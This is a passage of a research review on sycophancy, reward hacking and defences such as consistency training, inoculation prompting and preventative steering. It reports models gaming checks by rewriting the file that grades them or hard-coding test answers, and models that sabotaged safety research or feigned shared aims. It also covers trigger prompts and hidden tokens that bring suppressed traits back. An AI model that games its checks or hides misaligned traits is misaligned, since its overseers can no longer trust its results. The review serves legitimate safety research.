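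Any such penalty requires a detector that can reliably identify both agreement and false beliefs. If the detector mistakes a true belief for a false one, the penalty trains the model to contradict users who are right. If a model agrees with a true belief 90% of the time and the reward is otherwise neutral, the penalty from the example would lower this to about 86%. Agreement can also be implicit, as when an answer leaves out facts that contradict the user, and training may push the model towards forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, so its effect on capability is unknown.

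### Training a model to match its own answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use pairs of prompts to train a model. The "clean" prompt is an ordinary multiple-choice question, and the "wrapped" prompt adds a remark in which the user prefers a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model learns to respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one. This training doesn't need a detector of false beliefs.

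The first variant, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on outputs. The current model answers the clean prompt, and then learns by ordinary imitation to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. The second, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. Its loss is

loss = average, over layers and token positions, of ‖ h(wrapped) − h₀(clean) ‖²

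where h is the internal state during training and h₀ is the state of the original model. ACT compares only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because using all positions made training unstable. It never trains on an answer.

Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, with the clean answer as preferred and the wrapped one as rejected. For comparison, they trained models to imitate answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had written for an earlier study. The table shows how often two of the five models avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and how well they did on the broad MMLU exam without suggestions.

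| Training | Gemma 3 27B, avoids wrong suggestion | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoids wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

BCT and ACT both made Gemma considerably less sycophantic without lowering its MMLU score. BCT made Gemini somewhat less sycophantic but lowered its MMLU score by 1.2 points, while ACT did little to reduce Gemini's sycophancy and lowered the score by 2.5 points.

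Training on answers from the older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowered Gemini's MMLU score by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. A model that imitates answers also copies their mistakes and poor reasoning, so a strong model trained on a weak one's answers can get worse at much more than the target behaviour. BCT avoids this by training the model on its own answers. A gap in ability may not fully explain the drop, however, because the same answers lowered the score of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, by about 8 points, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably the stronger of the two.

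These results show that a model can become less sycophantic without losing much general knowledge, but not that it gives the user's opinion the right weight. The training target is the answer the model would give if the user had said nothing. In every sycophancy pair, the user prefers a wrong answer, so ignoring the user is always the best policy. Testing on MMLU without user suggestions can't detect the harm this might do. A better test would include users who suggest the right answer to questions the model gets wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much.

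### Assistants that remember their users

A false belief can also reach a model from an earlier conversation. Many assistants now have a memory system, which extracts short notes from past chats and adds relevant ones to later prompts. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related question. They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model chose the user's wrong option on a question it could answer correctly without any context.

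On moral questions, GPT-5.2 was sycophantic 5.7% of the time when its prompt included the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it had notes from the memory system Mem0 instead. Its accuracy on these two-option questions fell from 89.7% to 55.7%. On science and medicine questions, sycophancy rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The model may treat a note about someone's moral views as a preference to respect, which could explain part of the difference.

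The notes often recorded what the user believed but left out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, sycophancy was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception or criticised it. When the user had accepted the criticism and retracted the claim, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

Memories can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user's stored belief was right and the model's first answer was wrong, the model switched to the right answer in 38 to 43% of science and medical cases and 72 to 87% of moral cases. Blocking users' beliefs from memory would therefore also remove useful information.

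Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the harmful cases, in which adding memories makes the model abandon a correct answer. The input was the question, the memories or both. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and most results were below 70%. A filter based on these classifiers would let through many harmful memories or block many harmless ones. A better filter may be possible, though, since these classifiers were small and trained on a few hundred questions.

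Changing what the system stored worked better. The table shows three changes to Mem0, with accuracy on a separate test of recall from long conversations.

| Memory | Sycophancy, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions | Recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 41.0% | 56.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be wrong | 26.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that include the assistant's side | 20.3% | 76.0% | 75.2% |
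| Summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 83.0% | 75.7% |

The warning told the model to trust its memories less, and recall fell slightly. The summaries gave it more of the relevant evidence, including the assistant's objections, and recall improved. This supports the idea that reducing sycophancy doesn't have to make a model less useful when it has the information it needs to judge a claim. The summaries were about the same length as the notes, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Bensal and colleagues warn that summaries would probably work less well over long periods, because their version can't reconcile new information with old. The second change often wrongly recorded the assistant's correction as something the user believed.

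### Does a warmer tone make models less accurate?

People may want a friendly assistant without wanting it to agree with them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a model can be made friendlier without making it more likely to agree with users. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

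The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests of facts, medical knowledge and resistance to falsehoods. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when they also expressed emotion. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only those two tests would usually have missed the rise in errors.

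Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the errors, although the two sets of replies may have differed in other ways.

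Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They trained three models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, using the original replies in one version and warm rewrites in another. The original replies often did at least as much damage as the warm ones. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 65% on TruthfulQA with either version. On school mathematics, a DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. They blame the declines on the mismatch between casual conversations and the skills tested.

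Their control, which tests a different question from the cold one, shows that training on these conversations can harm a model whatever the tone. But the cold models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study learned from the same kind of conversation with little or no harm. The original replies also came from early versions of ChatGPT, so imitating them may have lowered scores for the same reason that training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers harmed Gemini.

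Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Training on warm replies to these prompts kept TruthfulQA scores within 2 points of the original and school mathematics scores within 4. This suggests that a warm tone need not reduce knowledge or reasoning. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions of the three models lost 9, 13 and 23 points.

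A third version matched its tone to the task, giving direct answers in mathematics, firm responses to users' false claims and warm ones for emotional support. It scored higher than the warm version on MASK in all three models, and one model improved by 20 points over its original score. But Llama's score on a programming test fell from 43% to 32%, and on a separate test of sycophancy its share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

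## Can a model learn from flawed data or rewards without taking up the flaw?

A developer who can't clean a dataset or correct a reward may still be able to change what the model learns from it. Two recent methods induce the unwanted trait during training, using a prompt or a change to the model's internal activity, and then remove that prompt or change afterwards. Models trained this way show much less of the trait. However, they often learn the wanted skill less well, and in some of them the trait returns under a prompt that resembles the one used in training.

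Much of this research concerns reward hacking, in which a model passes the automatic checks without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple setting. The model gets a few numbers and must write an expression that uses each one once and equals a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. It can also rewrite the file that checks the answer so that any answer passes. A solution counts as a hack if the check passes but the expression is wrong.

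Filtering by results doesn't remove such hacks. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the ones that passed the check, but about 1.2% of the kept solutions were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when the researchers first trained it to imitate the filtered solutions, it ended up hacking more than 96% of the time.

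### Asking for the flaw

Two teams proposed inoculation prompting in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming solutions that work only for the test shown in the prompt. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers and the test shown is that 3 and 8 give 8, a hard-coded solution always returns 8. Ordinary training pairs the task with this solution, so the model learns to hard-code. Inoculation prompting keeps the solution but adds a sentence to the task saying that the code should work only on the given test. After training, users give the model tasks without that sentence.

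The usual explanation is that the added sentence makes the flaw less surprising. For a choice between two answers, the training loss pushes up the score of the demonstrated answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the added sentence raises the model's probability of hard-coding from 2% to 90%, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.10. The sentence doesn't make correct Python syntax more predictable, so the model still learns the syntax at full strength.

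*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After training, when the instruction was left out, the model answered in English but still often in capitals. In another experiment, they first taught a smaller model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although a similar prompt for Alice, a character who writes in capitals, worked less well.

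Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case counts against the explanation, because inoculation worked on Qwen 2 7B even though none of the prompts made the model hard-code before training. With two of the four prompts, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, although every solution it had trained on was a hack.

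*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports figures for larger models on a similar task. It uses a later version, stratified inoculation prompting, which also trains the model on some clean solutions under ordinary prompts.

| Model | Hard-coded solutions, ordinary training | Hard-coded solutions, inoculated | Correct solutions, inoculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 65.4% |
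| Gemma 4 31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 67.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 60.3% |

A model that hard-codes nearly everything can't be solving many problems properly, so inoculation preserved most of the skill here. The clean solutions probably account for some of the preserved skill.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so asking for hacks produces more of them. Anthropic used inoculation prompting in this setting for a different purpose. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) found that models that learned to hack programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

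*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result in which a prompt that described hacking as acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. The models still hacked, but this method, called inoculation, had weakened the link between hacking and other misbehaviour. That is valuable for safety, but it doesn't give the user a working program. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

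In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to hack did so nearly every time and scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. With inoculation prompts, hacking models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Honest solutions would have failed these tests, so the experiment provides no evidence about programming skill. Jose and Stastny cite another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested.

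Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of hacking and defended that view in debate. But when it learned to hack, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from practising it.

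### Steering towards the trait

Preventative steering works on the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To build a persona vector for a trait such as evil, they collect answers that display the trait and answers that display its opposite, and record the model's internal state h at each layer while it processes them. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

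v = average h on trait answers − average h on opposite answers

During training, the program replaces h with h + εv, where ε sets the strength. It stops adding the vector once training ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that adding the vector during training leaves the model with less need to shift in that direction itself to fit the data.

Subtracting the same vector whenever a finished model runs can suppress a trait, but this disturbs every answer, including those in which the trait would never have appeared. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, declined as steering along an "evil" direction grew stronger. Preventative steering avoids this continuing disturbance because it is applied only during training, but it can block other things the model was meant to learn.

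### Do the two defences work in the same way?

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods, mainly by training Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice. They repeated their main measurements for five other traits (sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, pirate speech and writing in capitals) and tested evil on three other models. A language model rated the strength of each trait in the answers from 0 to 100.

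For a fair comparison, the researchers matched the methods by how much harmless learning each one blocked. They rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and set each method to a strength at which the model still learned to use capitals about half the time. At those strengths, steering reduced the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, and inoculation prompts reduced it to 31.5.

The methods differed much more on a model that already had the trait. When the researchers continued training an evil model on more malicious data, steering left its score 61 points lower than training with no defense, while a set of three inoculation prompts changed it by only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt worked better than a varied set, but much less well than steering.

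A toy calculation shows how steering during training can undo a trait. Suppose a model starts at 0 along the evil direction, fits the data best at 3, and has a loss of half the squared distance from that point. Without steering, training moves the model to 3. If the added vector supplies 3, the model doesn't move. If the vector supplies 5, training moves the model to −2, and it stays there when the vector is removed. A model that started at 3 would also end at −2. An inoculation prompt has little effect on a model that starts at 3, because that model already fits the data well with or without the prompt.

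Grant and colleagues' measurements partly fit this picture. They computed the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which training would change the model's internal state. A positive value means a push towards evil. The average was 0.0122 without a defence and −0.0214 with steering, so steering reversed the push. With inoculation prompts it was 0.0023, close to zero.

The loss also behaved differently. Inoculation prompts lowered it from 3.70 to 3.36 per token, as we would expect if they make the data less surprising. Steering at the main strength raised it to 3.97. The chain rule connects this to the push:

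d(loss)/dε = sum over token positions of (gradient of the loss with respect to h) · v

Strengthening the vector lowers the loss until the vector supplies as much of the trait as fitting the data requires. Beyond that point, the loss rises and training pushes the model away from the trait. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the push changed direction between ε = 0.5 and 0.75.

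To test whether the push matters, the researchers altered it directly, without adding a vector or a prompt. When they forced it away from evil, the score after one pass through the malicious data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it towards evil on ordinary data, the score rose from 0 to 97.7, though the answers became much less coherent.

But completely removing the push along the evil direction left the score at 89.6, so the model could learn the trait in other ways. Removing it during inoculation changed the score only from 1.2 to 1.1. The explanation accounts for part of the effect of steering and very little of the effect of inoculation prompts. A larger change in the push also didn't reliably give a better defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompts.

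Results were mixed for sycophancy and hallucination, the two traits closest to the failures of ordinary training. On data that displayed sycophancy, the score was 94.1 without a defence, 41.1 with the set of three prompts and 5.6 on average with a single fixed prompt. Steering with the sycophancy vector at a strength of 1.5 reduced it to 56.2. For hallucination, steering reduced the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Qwen3 4B, steering had almost no effect, while inoculation prompts reduced the score from 99.2 to 56.3. These tests concern a habit of making things up that a model learns from examples, and blocking that habit wouldn't supply facts missing from the training data, such as birthdays.

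Most of the detailed analysis covers one trait in one 7-billion-parameter model, and Grant and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights. They also sampled from several prompts where earlier work used one, which makes inoculation look weaker than it can be.

### Telling the trait from the skill

Both defences depend on a prompt or a vector being able to target the trait without affecting the skill. The defences that Grant and colleagues matched cut the use of capitals from 99.4% of the text to 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with prompts, even though malice and capital letters are unrelated and should be easy to separate. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

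A model can tie anything it learns to the prompt it saw in training. If every example carries the same unusual instruction, such as an inoculation prompt, the skill as well as the flaw may depend on that instruction and weaken when it is removed. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stratified version of inoculation, which tries to prevent this with a small set of examples that show the skill without the flaw. These examples make up 5% of the data, but the training program repeats them, under many different ordinary prompts, until they fill a quarter of the training run. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

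Across six pairs of traits, this version suppressed the unwanted trait better than plain inoculation and preserved more of the wanted one. The models also scored higher on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro than models trained on the same data without inoculation. If flawed examples get into the clean set, the unwanted trait spreads, but inoculating a clean example by mistake does little harm.

Related traits are harder to separate. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite a case from Wichers and colleagues in which inoculating a model against playfulness also made it harder for the model to learn empathy. Sycophancy can be even harder to separate from the skill being taught. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, users proposed answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and the model learned to praise them and then work through the solution. The users were always right, so no example contained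 a mistake, but the model still learned to agree with users who were wrong.

Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced this sycophancy, with a small loss of accuracy in most cases. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Africa and Holmes also got mixed results with newer models. After ordinary training, Qwen3.6 endorsed wrong answers 29.8% of the time. Stratified inoculation reduced this to 17.7%, but it made almost no difference in OLMo 3.1 (14.9% and 14.7%).

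Riché and colleagues compared several defences on nine pairs of traits. Their own method, the inoculation adapter, is a small set of extra weights trained to produce the flaw. The developer attaches it, keeps it fixed while the model learns the task, and then removes it. The plain adapter suppressed flaws strongly but preserved less of the skill than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Versions that adjusted the adapter's influence preserved more of the skill but suppressed less of the flaw. The results were too uncertain to establish how much better any version was than the older methods, but the trade-off between suppressing the flaw and preserving the skill appeared throughout.

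### Traits that come back

A model that learns a trait only as a response to a prompt still has the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. The trained model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Inoculation with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most training runs. With the sentence back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led the model to call itself Hitler at substantial rates, though these varied greatly between runs.

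An inoculation prompt is less likely to trigger misaligned replies later if the model learned from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The exact inoculation prompt later produced misaligned replies 12% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, compared with 22% if another model had written them. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt produced no misaligned replies. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting, but learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3 32B in the same way.

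Diluting bad data has a similar weakness. After training on data that was 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% when the prompt asked for a reply formatted like code.

Africa and Holmes tried to put the trigger out of users' reach. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, trained it to stand for the flaw, used it in place of the English inoculation prompt, and deleted it before release. On the tasks where the defence had a clear effect, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and at most 8% of the time after training with the token. But the token version lost more of the wanted skill in OLMo and did little against sycophancy. An attacker with the model's weights could still find strings that revived much of the trait in two of the three models, so the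 method does not remove the flaw.

Developers can delete the flaw if they can flag the bad examples. GRAFT, a form of gradient routing for reinforcement learning, sends what the model learns from flagged examples into extra parameters and then removes those parameters. Other methods separate memorized text in a similar way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports no hacking after the removal in small test environments, even with 16 routed examples for every one that could not be hacked. Penalising hacks did not eliminate them in five of the environments. Some of the model's improvement at the real task may come from the examples that could not be hacked.

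Deleting a flaw can hurt a model's performance more than hiding it does. In Africa and Holmes's programming test, GRAFT reduced Gemma's hard-coding to 2.3%, compared with 5.3% for stratified inoculation, but Gemma solved 32% of the problems correctly instead of 67%.

### Flaws nobody thought to name

A developer can't write an inoculation prompt for an unknown flaw, but the prompt doesn't have to describe the flaw exactly. Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent most emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. They also protected a model against a hidden trigger phrase with a prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token". But a prompt that described code-writing without mentioning any fault gave no protection.

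A developer could also use inoculation prompts as a precaution when they suspect a flaw. When Wichers and colleagues used these prompts with clean data, they found no significant loss of performance on the tasks they were teaching the models, although one model became worse at following instructions.

Inoculation prompting can't prevent a model from learning some flaws, even when developers know about them. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher, wanting it to learn only the French. No prompt could make the model write in the cipher before this training, so inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. Inoculation adapters did stop it, because the researchers could train an adapter on examples of the cipher, but they would still need to know that the cipher was there. A developer who had filtered the o4-mini solutions by whether they passed the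 check, and assumed that the rest were honest, would have had no reason to write a prompt or train an adapter against the hacks that remained.

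## How can one tell that the objective is the cause, and that a repair did no other damage?

Before choosing a repair, a developer needs to know whether the training objective favours the fault. If it does, more training on the same objective won't help. Several tests can help answer this question, but each can mislead when used alone.

### Work out what would score best

The easiest test, which needs no experiment, is to write down the objective and work out which outputs would score best. For the myth that appears in 30% of texts, the loss is lowest when the model repeats it 30% of the time, so the objective rewards some repetition. For the product of 1,241 and 123, the loss should be lowest when the model gives the right answer, because most texts that state the product state it correctly.

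The relevant optimum is the best that any learner could do with the text it actually has. With unlimited error-free text, the best predictor would state no falsehoods, so using that optimum would wrongly make invented birthdays look like ordinary defects rather than effects of the objective.

This calculation can't show that a real model has come close to the optimum. A model might repeat a myth because it misread the question. The calculation is also hard to do for behaviour with no fixed wording, such as flattery, because nobody can easily count how often it occurs in the training text.

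### Increase the pressure or the size

If the objective favours a behaviour, moving a model closer to the optimum should preserve or strengthen that behaviour. Best-of-N sampling is a quick way to do this for a reward, and Shapira and colleagues used it to confirm that sycophancy rises on prompts where the reward favours agreement. For text prediction, researchers have mostly compared models of different sizes. The studies that Xiong and colleagues review find that memorization grows roughly with the logarithm of model size.

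TruthfulQA, on which larger models were less truthful, was an early example of inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as models get better at the training objective. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find more examples. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. They attributed the 11 results to four causes:

- **Imitation of bad patterns (one task).** Larger models rejected a valid argument that people also often get wrong: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he doesn't have a dog; so he doesn't have a pet.
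- **Memorized text overriding the prompt (four tasks).** Asked for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models preferred "fonder".
- **An easier task that resembles the real one (four tasks).** Asked what a beagle is not, and offered "dog" or "pigeon", larger models tended to choose "dog".
- **Misleading examples in the prompt (two tasks).** The worked examples were correct but suggested the wrong rule.

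Many of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell with size and then rose. It only rose on one task and kept falling on the other four.

A fall in accuracy as models get larger is weak evidence that the objective favours the fault if it covers only a limited range of sizes. On the negated question about beagles, a small model answers at chance. A medium-sized model associates beagles with dogs but doesn't account for "not", so it scores below chance. A large model handles both. This suggests that the medium-sized model's fault is a stage in learning, which further training on the same objective removes.

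GPT-4 scored near 100% on the task that included the argument about John's pet, the only task that McKenzie and colleagues had attributed to imitation. But the right answer to every question in that task was "Yes", so a model that tended to say "Yes" would also have scored near 100%. On the altered quotations, GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

Even that result doesn't prove that the objective caused the failure. A perfect predictor would take the whole prompt into account, including the instruction to end in "heavy". Such instructions are rare in ordinary text, so learning to follow them lowers the loss very little, and a model may learn it late.

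In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the contest's tasks on newer models that reason before answering. They found little tendency for accuracy to fall as the reasoning got longer, but they could build new tasks on which it did. When they added irrelevant mathematical statements to a question about how many fruits an apple and an orange make, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. However, longer reasoning doesn't move a model closer to its training optimum, so these results provide little evidence about the objective's effects.

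TruthfulQA is also less useful for diagnosis than it was. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Developers also now train most models on much more than text prediction before release, so a good score from a finished assistant doesn't show what pretraining alone would produce. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, scored 74% on TruthfulQA before Shi and colleagues trained it to be warmer.

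A cleaner test is to evaluate one model at several points in its pretraining, which keeps the size and the data source fixed. McKenzie and colleagues did this with Anthropic models, from 34 million to 400 billion training tokens. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) applied the same idea to ten of the contest's tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA.

### Make the facts recur

If a model invents facts because it has seen too few of them, it should invent fewer when facts recur in training. Simply adding text is a poor way to test this, because new text brings its own one-off facts. Miao and Kearns instead kept the number of training examples at 10,000 and changed how often the same facts came up. They gave each true statement a random number of copies and then sampled from the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, with density

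γ ÷ x^(γ+1), for x of at least 1

A low γ gives some statements many copies, so few of the sampled facts are singletons, meaning facts that appear only once. In the training data for the small language models, the singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained with fewer singletons invented less and learned faster.

Repetition has the opposite effect on regurgitation, since models recite repeated text more. The same experiment can therefore help tell the two failures apart. If a fault persists no matter how often the facts are repeated, as when models invent references to much-cited books, missing data are probably not the main cause.

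### Change only the objective

The most direct test trains two models that differ only in their objective. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) did this by mixing the ordinary loss with a sharpened one:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

A language model gives each possible token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. The sharpened loss first divides the scores by 0.1, which makes the differences between them ten times as large. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the correct one scores 0.2 lower than the other. The model gives the correct token a probability of 45%, so the ordinary loss is 0.80. After sharpening, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Raising α therefore puts more pressure on the model to rank every training token first.

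Zhang and Emami took 1,000 questions from each of five tests. For each test, they repeated 50 questions many times in the training data and held back the other 950. With GPT-2 Small on a science test, raising α from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on the repeated questions and from 63.2% to 64.8% on the held-back ones. Accuracy on the repeated questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and test. Text that appeared only once also became easier for the model to predict.

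This is good evidence that the objective affects memorization even when the data and architecture stay the same. But some of the effects are tiny. The smallest is an increase of about 3 percentage points across the full range of α, or fewer than two of the 50 questions. The paper also gives GPT-2 Small's starting accuracy on unseen science questions as 46% in one table and 63% in another, so the trend is more reliable than the exact levels. Models also memorize at α = 0, so the experiment measures only the effect of extra pressure.

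von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared two objectives that developers already use. Left-to-right training is ordinary next-token prediction. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts out a middle section and moves it to the end, so that the model sees the text on both sides before predicting the missing part. This is common in models that complete computer code.

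Two models with 3 billion parameters were each trained on about 103 billion tokens, including excerpts from old books, each appearing between 1 and 128 times. The models did almost equally well on eight standard tests, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain a difference in memorization.

Given 100 tokens from a book, the left-to-right model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing the next 32 tokens exactly in 3,279 cases (about 1.0% of the passages tested), compared with 2,230 cases (about 0.7%) for the fill-in-the-middle model. But the fill-in-the-middle model reproduced more among excerpts repeated 128 times. It also did slightly better on a looser measure that allows gaps. For longer passages, it needed more repetitions to overtake the left-to-right model.

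The objective changed what the models memorized, but neither objective reduced memorization in every respect. The fill-in-the-middle copies were cut at different points each time, while the left-to-right copies were identical, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting a middle section from the effect of varying the copies.

### Audit the model's probabilities

The theory of hallucination predicts that a calibrated model will invent facts, so it helps to check whether a model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration is easy to estimate at a single probability threshold. An auditor samples real text and the model's own output, then compares how often the model's probability exceeds the threshold in each sample.

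For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364. Suppose the auditor takes 10,000 real answers and 10,000 generated ones, and the model assigns a probability above 1/364 to 62% of the real answers and 58% of the generated ones. The estimated miscalibration is 4 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 0.7 points. If the singleton rate is 20%, we should expect at least about 16% of the model's answers to be false, ignoring the bound's smaller terms. We would need no further explanation for a false-answer rate near that level.

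Kalai and colleagues suggest using training samples as the real text, but text the model hasn't seen is safer. If a model only recites its training data, an audit on training text would find no gap, but an audit on unseen text would.

Passing the audit doesn't show that a model knows anything. The audit also makes most sense for a pretrained model, because once a developer has trained the model to abstain, a large gap may indicate that the repair worked.

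### Two faults that look like objective-level failures

Mistakes in letter counting, which come partly from splitting words into tokens, can survive more training and more data, as an objective-level failure would. Kalai and colleagues show how such a limit in a model's design affects its error rate. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any model of a given design could achieve when judging whether answers are valid. On questions with C choices, one of them right, the model's own error rate is then at least

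2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

If there are two choices and even the best classifier of the model's type is wrong half the time (opt = 1/2), the model gets at least half the questions wrong, however long it trains. The objective isn't the cause, because right answers would lower the loss. When the task is counting the letters in a word, a developer can check this by giving the same model the word with its letters separated. If it then counts correctly, the obstacle was the way the text was split.

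The other case involves an automatic checker, as in the number puzzle where models could rewrite the file that checked their answers. The reward as written favoured cheating, so both the optimum and the effect of more training would suggest that the objective was the cause. But Shapira and colleagues class a bias in this kind of reward as a specification failure, because a correct checker would distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the developer makes the file read-only, models can no longer cheat by rewriting it, and honest solutions receive the same reward as before.

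One way to tell whether the objective is the cause is to ask whether a flawless version of the same checker or reward model would still favour the behaviour. For example, a flawless predictor of approval would still favour agreement if raters preferred it. The distinction between a flawed objective and a faulty checker is less clear for large programs, because no practical set of tests covers every input and fully correcting the checker may be impossible.

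### Compare repairs along the whole curve

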